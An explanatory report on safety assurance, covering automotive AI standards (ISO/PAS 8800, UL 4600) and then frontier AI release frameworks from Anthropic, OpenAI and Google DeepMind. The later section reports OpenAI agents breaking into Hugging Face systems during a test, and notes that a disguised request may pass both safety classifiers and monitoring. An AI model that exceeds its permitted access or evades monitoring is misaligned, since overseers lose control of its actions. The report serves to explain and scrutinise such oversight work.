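| The set has equal numbers of every sign in the UK regulations | They merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and use fewer of the many speed limit signs |
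| Samples cover every viable combination of conditions | They add synthetic images because there are too few with heavy rain |

Removing German signs is one of the weaker answers. It doesn't add the British signs missing from the German images, although the fourth requirement covers every sign in the UK regulations.

The last requirement is very hard to meet with a set of this size. Hawkins divides rain, fog and glare into four levels each, and light, obscuration and damage into three each, which makes 1,728 combinations. Dividing 52,000 images equally among 43 classes would give each class about 1,200, less than one per combination, although some combinations may never occur on the road.

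Synthetic images help fill the gaps. The developers add fog with simple mathematical models and add glare and rain with generative AI, and they check random samples of the AI's images. These images are good evidence only if synthetic rain affects the network the same way real rain does, which people can't establish just by looking at the images.

### Designing and testing the network

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to justify their choice of AI technology and to take measures that prevent errors or limit their consequences. The options listed in an August 2024 draft include redundancy, robust training, monitoring for unfamiliar inputs and, in a short entry, "alignment of intention".

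In the traffic-sign example, the developers choose YOLO ("you only look once"), a widely used object detector. They start from a network already used in an autonomous truck, which saves much of the training. They then train many candidates, keep those that meet both mAP requirements on the internal test images, and choose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. They record the reasons for these choices in a log.

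Verification checks whether the AI system meets its AI safety requirements. Validation checks whether the system, once in the vehicle, meets the safety requirements that the vehicle engineers set. Hawkins covers the verification of the network, for which people who did not develop it assemble a separate set of images. The set includes extra examples of extreme conditions and of combinations that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

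Fog is particularly difficult for this car's camera, so the developers aim to show that the network is at least as good at spotting stop signs in fog as a competent human driver. They use DeepCert, which combines testing with formal verification, to find out how much artificial haze the network can tolerate. The selected network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins doesn't convert this level into a visibility in metres or give a human driver's score, so the test shows where the network stops meeting its requirement but not whether a human would do better in the same fog.

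If the network meets its requirements in only part of the input space, the developers must report this to the vehicle engineers. They can also add foggy images, change the design, or renegotiate the requirements so that the car drives itself only up to a certain level of fog.

### Safety analysis, the assurance argument and monitoring

In safety analysis, engineers look for errors that could breach the AI safety requirements, trace their causes and identify countermeasures. In fault tree analysis, for example, they start from an accident and work backwards. They might trace a missed stop sign to fog, and then to a shortage of foggy training images.

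For the hands-off feature, Abbaspour and colleagues traced a possible collision to a hidden learning problem in the network that decides whether the car is on a suitable road. They then required several kinds of sensor to confirm the car's location. If the system's confidence falls below 0.80, it must alert the driver and start slowing the car within 100 milliseconds.

The assurance argument connects this work to the claim that the AI is safe enough. Hawkins begins the argument with the first requirements and adds a fragment after each stage. A reader should be able to trace the haze result back to the required mAP score, then to the 95% of frames, and then to the permissible number of missed signs. If a link is missing, such as the one between the score and the percentage of frames, a good test result doesn't support the claim about the car.

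The argument can become outdated once the car is on the road. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore has developers collect data from vehicles in use, evaluate any new risks, and re-examine the argument periodically. If they retrain the network to recognise a new kind of sign, they must approve the modified system again before releasing it.

### A battery estimate without cameras

The lifecycle also applies to AI that isn't used to perceive the road. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) studies a neural network that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may keep charging a full battery, which could then overheat and, in the worst case, release gas into the passenger compartment.

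The network's only inputs are voltage, current and temperature. Skoglund and colleagues consider ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 sufficient for a system like this, without ISO 21448, because it has no complex sensors such as cameras or radar. The network can still have a functional insufficiency. For example, it performs well at 25°C but might misjudge the charge in freezing weather, even when every sensor is working correctly.

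Their design puts the network in a "safety cage". Ordinary software monitors the battery's voltage and temperature and blocks any estimate from the network that could lead to dangerous overheating. Engineers can develop this monitor under ISO 26262 and use ISO/PAS 8800 only for the network. As with the robot arm's person detector, a monitor for the stop-sign detector would need its own source of information, such as a reliable map of the signs. Even for the battery, the network is free of safety requirements only if the monitor can catch all of the network's dangerous failures.

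To see how the network reacts to faulty inputs, the researchers fixed single bits of its input numbers at 0 or 1 and compared the estimates with the originals. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. Fixing bits at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs, but these temperature faults changed the estimates least, so engineers couldn't have predicted the danger from the size of the input error alone. When one important bit of the voltage was stuck at 1, the estimate was significantly wrong only below about 44% charge, so a test on a fuller battery could have missed the problem.

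These results are a reason to have a monitor, but they aren't evidence that this one works, since Skoglund and colleagues leave testing it to future work. The data also came from discharging batteries, whereas overcharging happens while the car is plugged in, though the researchers consider the results illustrative for charging as well.

### Who sets the acceptable level of risk

ISO/PAS 8800 sets no general target for the risk that remains after this work. ISO says detailed requirements for reducing risk to an acceptably low level are not possible because the uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so fast. Each project has to make its own argument that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

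The two examples support this reasoning for technical measures, since an mAP score doesn't apply to a battery. A limit on injuries per million miles could apply to both, but it belongs to the vehicle-level analysis, which ISO/PAS 8800 leaves to other standards. Two carmakers could therefore both conform to ISO/PAS 8800 while accepting different levels of risk.

In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. They argue that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component, and that this has not happened for Level 3 and above. They also argue that the other standards don't fill this gap. ISO 26262 expects engineers to resolve every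 error they find, but a pedestrian detector will always make some. ISO 21448 suggests deriving targets for components but is vague about how.

The problem is smaller when a driver supervises. For a lane-keeping system, Werling and colleagues would limit the steering force so that the driver can correct most mistakes. The system might then be allowed one failure every 1,000 hours, a rate that road tests can demonstrate. Without a supervising driver, the components that detect danger have to be far more reliable. The traffic-sign example illustrates the objection because it concerns a self-driving car and leaves the permissible number of missed signs blank.

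Werling and colleagues fill the gap by modelling how errors in each component affect the whole car. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a lidar and a radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. To allow for the limited data, the researchers estimate the failure probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ as 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two fail is

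p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011,

or about 1 in 90,000. Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, so the model reduces the necessary data by a factor of 100.

The benefit depends on failures being independent, as with the robot arm's two networks. If heavy rain blinded two sensors together in just 1 encounter in 10,000, the car would fail about ten times as often as the calculation predicts. For the real system, BMW's framework therefore also includes an analysis of how failures depend on one another and simulations of many hazardous scenarios, including the likely injuries. According to the paper, its examples sacrifice some realism, particularly in their numbers, so they don't show how safe the BMW system is.

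Abbaspour and colleagues come closest to replying, although they don't present their method as a reply. They would give each AI requirement a measurable limit, use tests to estimate the resulting risk to the vehicle, and compare that risk with a target such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk was too high, they would tighten the requirements and test again.

The paper's method lets engineers test whether a network meets an error target, but it doesn't tell them how to choose a target that keeps undesired events within the limit. In the paper's example, the hands-off feature's network is allowed one false classification every ten hours, or every 1,000 kilometres at 100 km/h. The feature then stays within the limit only if no more than 1 in 1,000 of these errors leads to an undesired event. To check this, engineers would need to know how often drivers notice the mistake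 and take back the wheel, which the paper doesn't estimate.

### The planned replacement

ISO's catalogue has listed ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision since 10 February 2026. An earlier plan would have split it into two parts but kept it as a publicly available specification. ISO has abandoned the proposals for both parts, dropping the second, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, on 16 March 2026.

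ISO now plans a series of full International Standards, which need broader agreement than a publicly available specification. It registered the first two projects on 7 October 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the vocabulary and concepts for the series, and *Part 2* will contain the general requirements. Registration comes before the committee drafts, so publication is probably years away.

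The same working group began two technical reports on 2 June 2026. One, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, could provide more worked examples like the traffic-sign detector. The other, DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, would be a natural place to explain how to derive an error rate for a network from an acceptable risk for the vehicle, although its title doesn't mention this.

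## Assessing an autonomous product's safety case under UL 4600

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle to other standards. UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle but doesn't set a numerical level of acceptable risk either. Its requirements apply to the safety case, in which the developer argues that the product is safe enough. The assessor judges whether that argument is well formed and reasonably complete. The assessment doesn't include a pass/fail driving test.

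UL 4600 grew out of an event in April 2018, a month after a self-driving Uber prototype killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Because the industry had not settled on a technology or a way of testing it, Underwriters Laboratories let developers choose their own sensors and software, and standardised how they explain why the result is safe. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University was the lead technical contributor, and later wrote *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* with the lawyer William Widen.

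### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), from the company that helped write UL 4600, restate these as questions: what "safe" means, why the developer thinks the vehicle is safe, and where the data are. Safety cases are well established in aerospace and railways, and researchers have since proposed them for frontier models.

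The top claim of a safety case might be that a driverless taxi is acceptably safe in a particular city. The developer breaks this into narrower claims until each can be supported with evidence. In the scope section of the third edition, UL (2023) gives the example of a vehicle whose operational design domain excludes snow. The developer still has to deal with snow, because it may start to fall during a trip despite a clear forecast. In the example, the developer argues that the vehicle can stop safely in its lane, and that snow is so rare there that the extra risk from occasional stops is acceptable.

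For the taxi, that branch of the argument would need several kinds of evidence. Weather records could show how often it snows, track tests could show that the car stops safely on a slippery road, and crash data could help estimate how often other drivers hit a stopped car. The developer would also have to show that the car detects the snow. Without that evidence, the branch fails even if the other results are good.

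UL 4600 calls the subject of the safety case the "item", which can include infrastructure, services and support as well as the vehicle. The taxi's item might include its maps, a remote route planner and the depot staff who clean its cameras. Cleaning matters because a stop-sign detector that meets every requirement under ISO/PAS 8800 still works poorly when the lens is dirty.

The developer has some freedom in choosing evidence. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a claim in the UL 4600 voting draft that the vehicle perceives its surroundings acceptably well. The developer must support this claim with at least the rates of missed objects and false detections, and argue that both are low enough.

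### Prompts and the hazard log

Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement, and the "prompt elements" under it list topics that the safety case should address. These prompts make up much of the third edition's 291 pages. They are mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, and some describe pitfalls. Topics include lightning striking a moving vehicle and a black tyre tread lying on a freshly paved black road.

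Developers can skip prompts that don't apply to their product. But if they exclude a condition from the operational design domain, they have to argue that the exclusion doesn't create an unacceptable risk. UL gives the example of a vehicle that uses a map to avoid unpaved, unmarked roads. A road being repaved may temporarily have no markings while still open to traffic, so the developer also needs a way to find such roads quickly.

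A list written by many experts will probably include hazards that a single team would miss, but it can't include everything. A robot maker, for example, might not think of a worker lying on the floor. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) says that its requirements are necessary but possibly not sufficient, and that design teams are expected to add their own prompts.

Underwriters Laboratories' *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), the first edition, also requires the developer to keep a log of the hazards it has identified, but accepts any reasonable way of finding them. An assessor can use this hazard log to check the argument. If the log lists "car stops in lane during snow" and no claim in the safety case addresses that hazard, the case has a gap.

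### Safety performance indicators

Some claims may prove false once the vehicle is in service. UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators, measurements that the developer ties to particular claims and compares with a threshold. Suppose the taxi company argues that its fleet will stop for snow rarely enough, on the assumption that this will happen at most 20 times in a winter. If the fleet stops a twenty-first time, the claim is false, and the company has to respond even if nobody has been hurt.

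The number of stops is a leading indicator because it can reveal a problem before an accident. The number of drivers who run into stopped taxis is a lagging indicator. UL 4600 doesn't allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone.

An indicator can also stay within its threshold while the claim behind it is false. If the taxi fails to recognise light snow, it will drive on, and the count of stops will stay low. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, propose monitoring the indicators themselves. One of their monitors checks for accidents that occur without any lower-level indicator having crossed its threshold.

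A developer can respond to a breach by reducing the vehicles' speed, restricting where they drive, retraining the software or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. Ratiu and colleagues warn that even a leading indicator may not leave enough time to respond, and that the time depends on the size of the fleet. If a fault causes one crash per million miles and each taxi drives 200 miles a day, a fleet of 10 will have a crash about every 500 days, and a fleet of 1,000 about every five days. The larger fleet collects evidence faster, but its engineers have much less time to act on it.

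### The two assessments

Conformance depends on a self-assessment and an independent assessment. According to Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in 2021, experts within the development team judge the technical substance of the safety case, while the independent assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and whether each claim can be traced to its evidence. The assessor may be an employee of the developer, although Koopman encourages companies to use an outside firm.

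An independent assessor may therefore make fewer technical judgments than the development team. The assessor should notice that the taxi company has no stopping tests in snow, but might rely on the development team to decide whether the tests it did run used a realistic road surface. The second edition revised the assessment requirements in 2022. The third still requires both kinds of assessment, according to UL Standards & Engagement.

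A company whose safety case conforms to UL 4600 receives no certificate and doesn't have to announce the result. The assessment report describes how far the developer has met the requirements but doesn't disclose the safety case. Companies can also use UL 4600 only as guidance. UL Standards & Engagement notes that Waymo and Aurora refer to the standard in documents about their safety cases, but these references don't show that an assessor has found either company's case to conform.

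### What UL 4600 leaves to the developer

Underwriters Laboratories (2020) announced that the first edition of UL 4600 set no pass/fail criteria or acceptable level of risk, and didn't cover road testing or the ethics of releasing a product. Most of this still holds for the third edition, which the American National Standards Institute's web store lists as the most recent. That edition treats the level of risk society should accept as a policy question outside its scope. UL Solutions (2023), a company that sells assessments, confirms that the standard sets no fixed number of test miles either.

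The third edition excludes road tests of prototypes only to the extent that the safety argument relies on a human driver or supervisor, which is a narrower exclusion than the announcement suggests. It treats handovers similarly. If a car is supposed to give its driver ten seconds' warning, an assessor can check whether the safety case shows that it does, but whether ten seconds is enough for the driver is out of scope.

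Under UL 4600, as Koopman and Widen summarise it, a product is safe if the risk that remains after mitigation is acceptable for the whole item "as defined by the safety case". The developer writes the safety case and therefore chooses the level of acceptable risk. An assessor can object if the case does not justify that level, but UL 4600 sets no numerical limit that the assessor could use to show that the level is too high.

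### Why test driving alone is not enough

A developer might hope to avoid much of the argument by driving so many miles that the record speaks for itself. For deaths, the number of miles is very large. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the probability of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n.

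To show a rate below 1 death per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death. If one death occurred, the fleet would need to drive about 475 million miles.

*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) puts the average road death rate at about 1 per 74 million miles in the United States and 1 per 192 million in the United Kingdom. Showing that an automated car is no worse than average would take about 220 million miles without a death in the United States and 580 million in the United Kingdom. At the time, each robotaxi company was claiming perhaps one to three million miles. Three million miles without a death only shows that the rate is below 1 per million miles, an upper limit 74 times the US average.

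Robotaxis now operate in about ten cities, so they accumulate mileage faster. But small improvements are much harder to demonstrate than rough equality. If a car really caused 10% fewer deaths per mile than the American average, it would take roughly 20 billion miles to be 95% confident that it was safer at all.

The formula also relies on assumptions that may not hold for a robotaxi fleet. As with retraining the robot arm's network, a software update weakens the evidence from earlier miles. Failures may not be independent, because every car runs the same software. One bad update, or a power cut that turns off the traffic lights, could cause many crashes at once after years without any.

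Injuries are more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. Waymo reported in 2025 that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. This is substantial evidence about injuries, but using it to predict deaths requires assuming that injuries and deaths are related in the same way for robotaxis as for human drivers. UL 4600 therefore requires developers to argue that their mix of analysis, simulation, closed-course tests and road tests is good enough, both for the first version of the vehicle and for every update.

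### Positive risk balance

Many developers choose positive risk balance as their acceptable level of risk. A German government ethics commission made the idea prominent in 2017, when it said that licensing automated vehicles was justifiable only if they were expected to cause less harm than human drivers. The rule is easy to explain, and it gives developers a comparison that UL 4600 does not provide.

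It is hard to compare robotaxis fairly with human drivers. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest. A company that drove only on the safest roads and compared itself with people on the most dangerous ones would look about five times safer even if it drove no better. Vehicle age can also skew the comparison, since robotaxis are usually newer than the average car and have better safety equipment.

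Koopman and Widen call one version of this problem a risk subsidy. Suppose automatic emergency braking makes a new car much safer, and its self-driving software makes it somewhat more dangerous. The car could still be safer than the average older car, even though it would be safer still with the software switched off. They cite an analysis by Noah Goodall, which estimated that, after adjustments, early users of one driver assistance feature had 11% more crashes with the feature on than off.

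Even a fair comparison can hide who bears the risk. The following figures are invented:

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Automated vehicles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | −20 |

The automated vehicles have a positive risk balance because total deaths fall by a fifth. But pedestrian deaths rise by half, and the pedestrians didn't choose to use the vehicles. This outcome conflicts with a 2020 European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles, which recommends that no category of road user face a higher risk even if the total falls.

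### Safety as a set of constraints

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen propose calling a system acceptably safe only if its safety case shows that it meets every safety constraint. A constraint is a limit that the people affected place on risk or on some other aspect of the system. One constraint could be positive risk balance, and another could be that pedestrian deaths must not increase. Under the second constraint, the vehicles in the table would fail no matter how many other lives they saved.

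They base their argument on incidents that older definitions of safety handle badly. In one, a robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the person, and then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian underneath. Pulling over normally reduces risk. The third edition of UL 4600 sets requirements for what a vehicle does after an incident, so a safety case today would have to address this kind of behaviour.

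The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. A car that can't handle a situation may reduce its own risk of a crash by stopping where it is, but it may also block a fire engine. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents had harmed a person. Eleven occurred in or near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district, and assessing each incident separately would miss that pattern. On another occasion, a concert overloaded the mobile network and stranded a line of robotaxis on streets unrelated to the event.

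ISO 26262 counts only injuries to people as harm. UL 4600 uses the broader term "loss", which also covers injuries to animals and damage to property or the environment. Koopman and Widen would add "negative societal externalities", so a delayed fire engine would count as a loss even if the house didn't burn down.

One objection to "absence of unreasonable risk" concerns how engineers use the definition as much as what it says. Carmakers assess hazards one at a time and call the vehicle safe when none of them poses an unreasonable risk. In a hypothetical vehicle with 200 hazards that each cause 1 death per 10 billion miles, the hazards would together cause 1 death per 50 million miles, which is worse than the average American driver. UL 4600 partly answers this because its assessment covers the risk of the whole item and it highly recommends adding up the individual risks.

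The developer also has to find the hazards before releasing the vehicle. ISO 21448 is based on the assumption that developers can find enough of them. Koopman and Widen doubt this because rare hazards may account for much of the risk. If there were 1,000 hazards and a car met each of them once in 100 million miles, a test of a million miles would reveal about ten. Fixing all ten would remove only 1% of the encounters. The indicators in UL 4600 are meant to reveal some of the remaining hazards after release.

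ISO 26262 refers to society's moral standards, so "unreasonable" risk could be read to cover blocked fire engines and unfair patterns of harm. But Koopman and Widen argue that companies interested mainly in compliance have a strong incentive to choose the cheapest interpretation. The recalled system that rolled through stop signs illustrates their concern. Even if a study showed that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions, the system's makers would still have automated a breach of traffic law.

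### The case for a single measure of net risk

The opposing view is that the number of people killed or injured matters more than anything else on the list. Koopman and Widen attribute an influential version of this view to Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, whose 2017 report *The Enemy of Good* popularised the idea of deploying automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than human drivers. UL Standards & Engagement cites a RAND estimate that automated vehicles could prevent 600,000 deaths over 35 years.

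On this view, enforcing a constraint can increase the number of deaths. If a regulator kept the vehicles in the table off the road until they no longer endangered pedestrians, 20 more people would die in each year of delay. Koopman and Widen accept that some constraints might reduce net safety. Their definitions require developers to consider everyone a loss might affect but give no rule for choosing between conflicting constraints.

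A single total is also harder to manipulate. If a critic compared 20 groups of road users and nothing had changed for any of them, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would look worse at the usual 5% significance level, assuming the comparisons were independent. A long list of constraints could therefore block a vehicle because of random variation in the data.

These are good reasons to measure net risk, but it is a poor guide for deciding on the first release, because nobody can confirm a 10% reduction in deaths until the vehicles have driven billions of miles and are already in wide use. A rule that the car must stop at stop signs or make way for a fire engine is much easier to check in advance. The pedestrian constraint is also hard to check in advance. If pedestrians account for a fifth of deaths, as in the table, it would take more than a billion miles without a pedestrian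 death to show that their death rate is no worse than the American average.

The two approaches may also conflict less often than the table suggests. Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, a larger reduction than for injury crashes overall. If these company figures are right, its cars meet both the net-risk test and a constraint on pedestrian injuries, though the figures don't show whether the cars obstruct emergency services.

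### The safety case in ISO/TS 5083

ISO/TS 5083 (2025) also requires a safety case for automated driving, but it covers more of the work of producing one than UL 4600 does. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) describes ISO/TS 5083 as covering design, verification and validation, with risk criteria and validation metrics. UL 4600 prescribes no overall design process and focuses on whether the finished argument is coherent.

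Under ISO/TS 5083, the safety case shows that particular driving features are acceptably safe in particular environments. UL 4600 extends the case to the surrounding infrastructure and the company's processes. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) says that ISO/TS 5083 is aimed particularly at Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3, a driver must take over when the system requests it, and UL 4600 doesn't cover whether the driver can do so safely.

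Mudunuri and colleagues recommend using ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600 together. A taxi company could plan its stopping tests under ISO/TS 5083, then use UL 4600's prompts to check whether it had overlooked snow that wasn't forecast.

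## Deciding whether a frontier model may be released under a developer's framework

A company that follows a frontier framework first checks whether its model can do any of a few very dangerous things, and judges its safeguards only if it can. Under UL 4600, by contrast, a company writes a safety case for one product in one kind of place.

Three frameworks show how developers make this decision: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025); and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025. OpenAI is rewriting its framework because its models are approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly date from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Version 2 still appears to be the latest version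 OpenAI has published.

### Choosing the dangers and setting the thresholds

Each company first chooses which dangers to track, then describes how a model could lead to harm. Anthropic describes two cases for chemical and biological weapons. In the first, someone with an undergraduate science degree wants to make a known weapon but lacks the skill. In the second, a team with millions of dollars wants to develop a new weapon and would normally need one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic sets one threshold, CB-1, where a model would make up for the missing skill, and another, CB-2, where a model would remove the need for the specialist.

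The table summarises the thresholds for biology, cyberattacks and AI research. A zero-day exploit is a way to attack software through a flaw its maker doesn't know about.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | CB-1: can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-2: can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop new ones | High: gives novices meaningful help in making known threats. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human intervention | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
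| Cyberattacks | None | High: "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Critical: develops zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | Gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale |
| AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | High: worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: can improve itself with fully automated research | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI |

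OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold describes the harm that would follow. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. This might happen if the model automated attacks that most targets could already block.

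The companies also differ on how bad an outcome has to be. For OpenAI, harm is severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and gives no number. For new biological weapons, its benchmark is consequences similar to those of COVID-19 or worse. Google DeepMind's thresholds use the term "severe scale", also without a number. An attack that killed 500 people would count as catastrophic under California's SB 53, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but would fall short of OpenAI's definition.

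Anthropic and OpenAI each handle the legal definition in a document separate from their voluntary frameworks. Anthropic addresses California's SB 53 in a compliance framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 and the European code of practice, though it still describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). California's Attorney General may be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in a voluntary framework.

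### Testing the model, matching the safeguards and deciding

The company then tests the model. OpenAI combines automated tests, which it can repeat often, with slower investigations such as attempts by outside experts to misuse the model. Neither company commits to a particular score that would decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic fixed some tests in advance in its first policy, but in 2024 it replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold. It now says it can't give highly specific detail in advance about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

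If the model has reached a threshold, the company compares its safeguards with the danger. For CB-1, Anthropic promises protections at least as robust as its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include classifiers, separate AI models that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, prompts that get around the safeguards, and restricts access to the model's weights. These measures are meant to keep individuals and small teams from becoming significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the weights.

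Several layers of safeguards, like the robot arm's two networks, help much less if they fail together. A user who disguises a request well enough to get past the classifiers may also hide it from later monitoring.

OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, because the company's own staff and systems could misuse the model or lose control of it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The blogger ailabwatch replied in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company must be that they work, and so don't commit it to much.

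At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide. Google DeepMind requires an internal governance body to find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model that has reached a threshold.

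As the last step, developers usually publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safeguards, with each major release. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report on all its models every three to six months. An outside reviewer must examine the full report if a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk.

None of the three frameworks defines "safe" or "safety" in the way the engineering standards do, so readers have to infer the meaning from the release rules. For OpenAI, a model seems to be safe enough if it is below High or if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. For Google DeepMind, it seems to be safe enough if it is below every threshold or if the company's reviewers accept the argument for its safeguards. Anthropic's current rule is looser, and is better described as a test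 of whether a release is worth the risk than of whether the model is safe. Its leaders have to explain why the benefits to the world justify the risks, which allows them to release a model they consider significantly risky.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

OpenAI had to apply its highest cyber threshold for the first time in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this on experts' views and several days of internal evaluations, which showed significant advances in coding and cybersecurity.

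Uncertainty was enough for OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. By 18 August, OpenAI had isolated more of its workloads from the internet and set up monitoring designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. It had also halted two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and was holding back its largest planned run.

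Version 2 of the framework described in detail what a High model needs, but for a Critical model it only required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI therefore had to write the Critical standard while it already had a model that needed it. Whether the August pause counted as a halt is debatable, because OpenAI stopped much of the work on Astra but continued to evaluate the model.

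After further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could discover previously unknown security holes and work out attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets, without a human directing each step. This finding concerns Astra's ability and doesn't include an estimate of how many attacks would follow a release or how much damage they would do, so nobody can compare it directly with a tolerable rate of harm.

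OpenAI began the release two days later with a limited set of organisations and planned to extend it within days to paying ChatGPT users and software developers. The public version of the model refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. The case for releasing the public version depends almost entirely on the refusals and monitoring withstanding attempts to defeat them.

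Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold for an equally capable model to cross. In an earlier version, Anthropic recognised that AI could pose serious risks by automating destructive attacks, but put off setting a threshold because the right level was unclear. Version 3.0 dropped the category, and version 3.4 doesn't restore it. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic still tests for cyber abilities, but that its policy doesn't commit the company to act on the results.

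### Claude Opus 5.5 and the two biology thresholds

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 after finding that it reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Reaching CB-1 means Anthropic believes, or cannot confidently rule out, that the model without its safeguards could significantly help someone with basic training make a known weapon. Under the policy, this finding required the ASL-3 protections described above.

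To test for CB-1, a developer can give people with basic training a weapons-related task and compare those who use the model with those who don't. CB-2 is harder to test. The developer has to judge whether a funded team could design, check, produce and spread a new agent without the rare specialist it would otherwise have to recruit. Running the whole project as an experiment would be unsafe, so testers have to examine parts of it and judge how well the model would connect them. Anthropic also measures the model's help against what people could do if the best AI models of 2023 were the only ones available. If the baseline moved forward with each release, a new model would look less dangerous because the previous one was already helpful.

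If the model had crossed CB-2, Anthropic's obligations would have grown less than the size of the danger suggests. For a model that crosses this threshold, the company plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting them. It recommends that the whole industry go further and make theft difficult even for well-resourced attackers, but it doesn't promise to do so on its own.

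### A threshold that Anthropic crossed on a forecast

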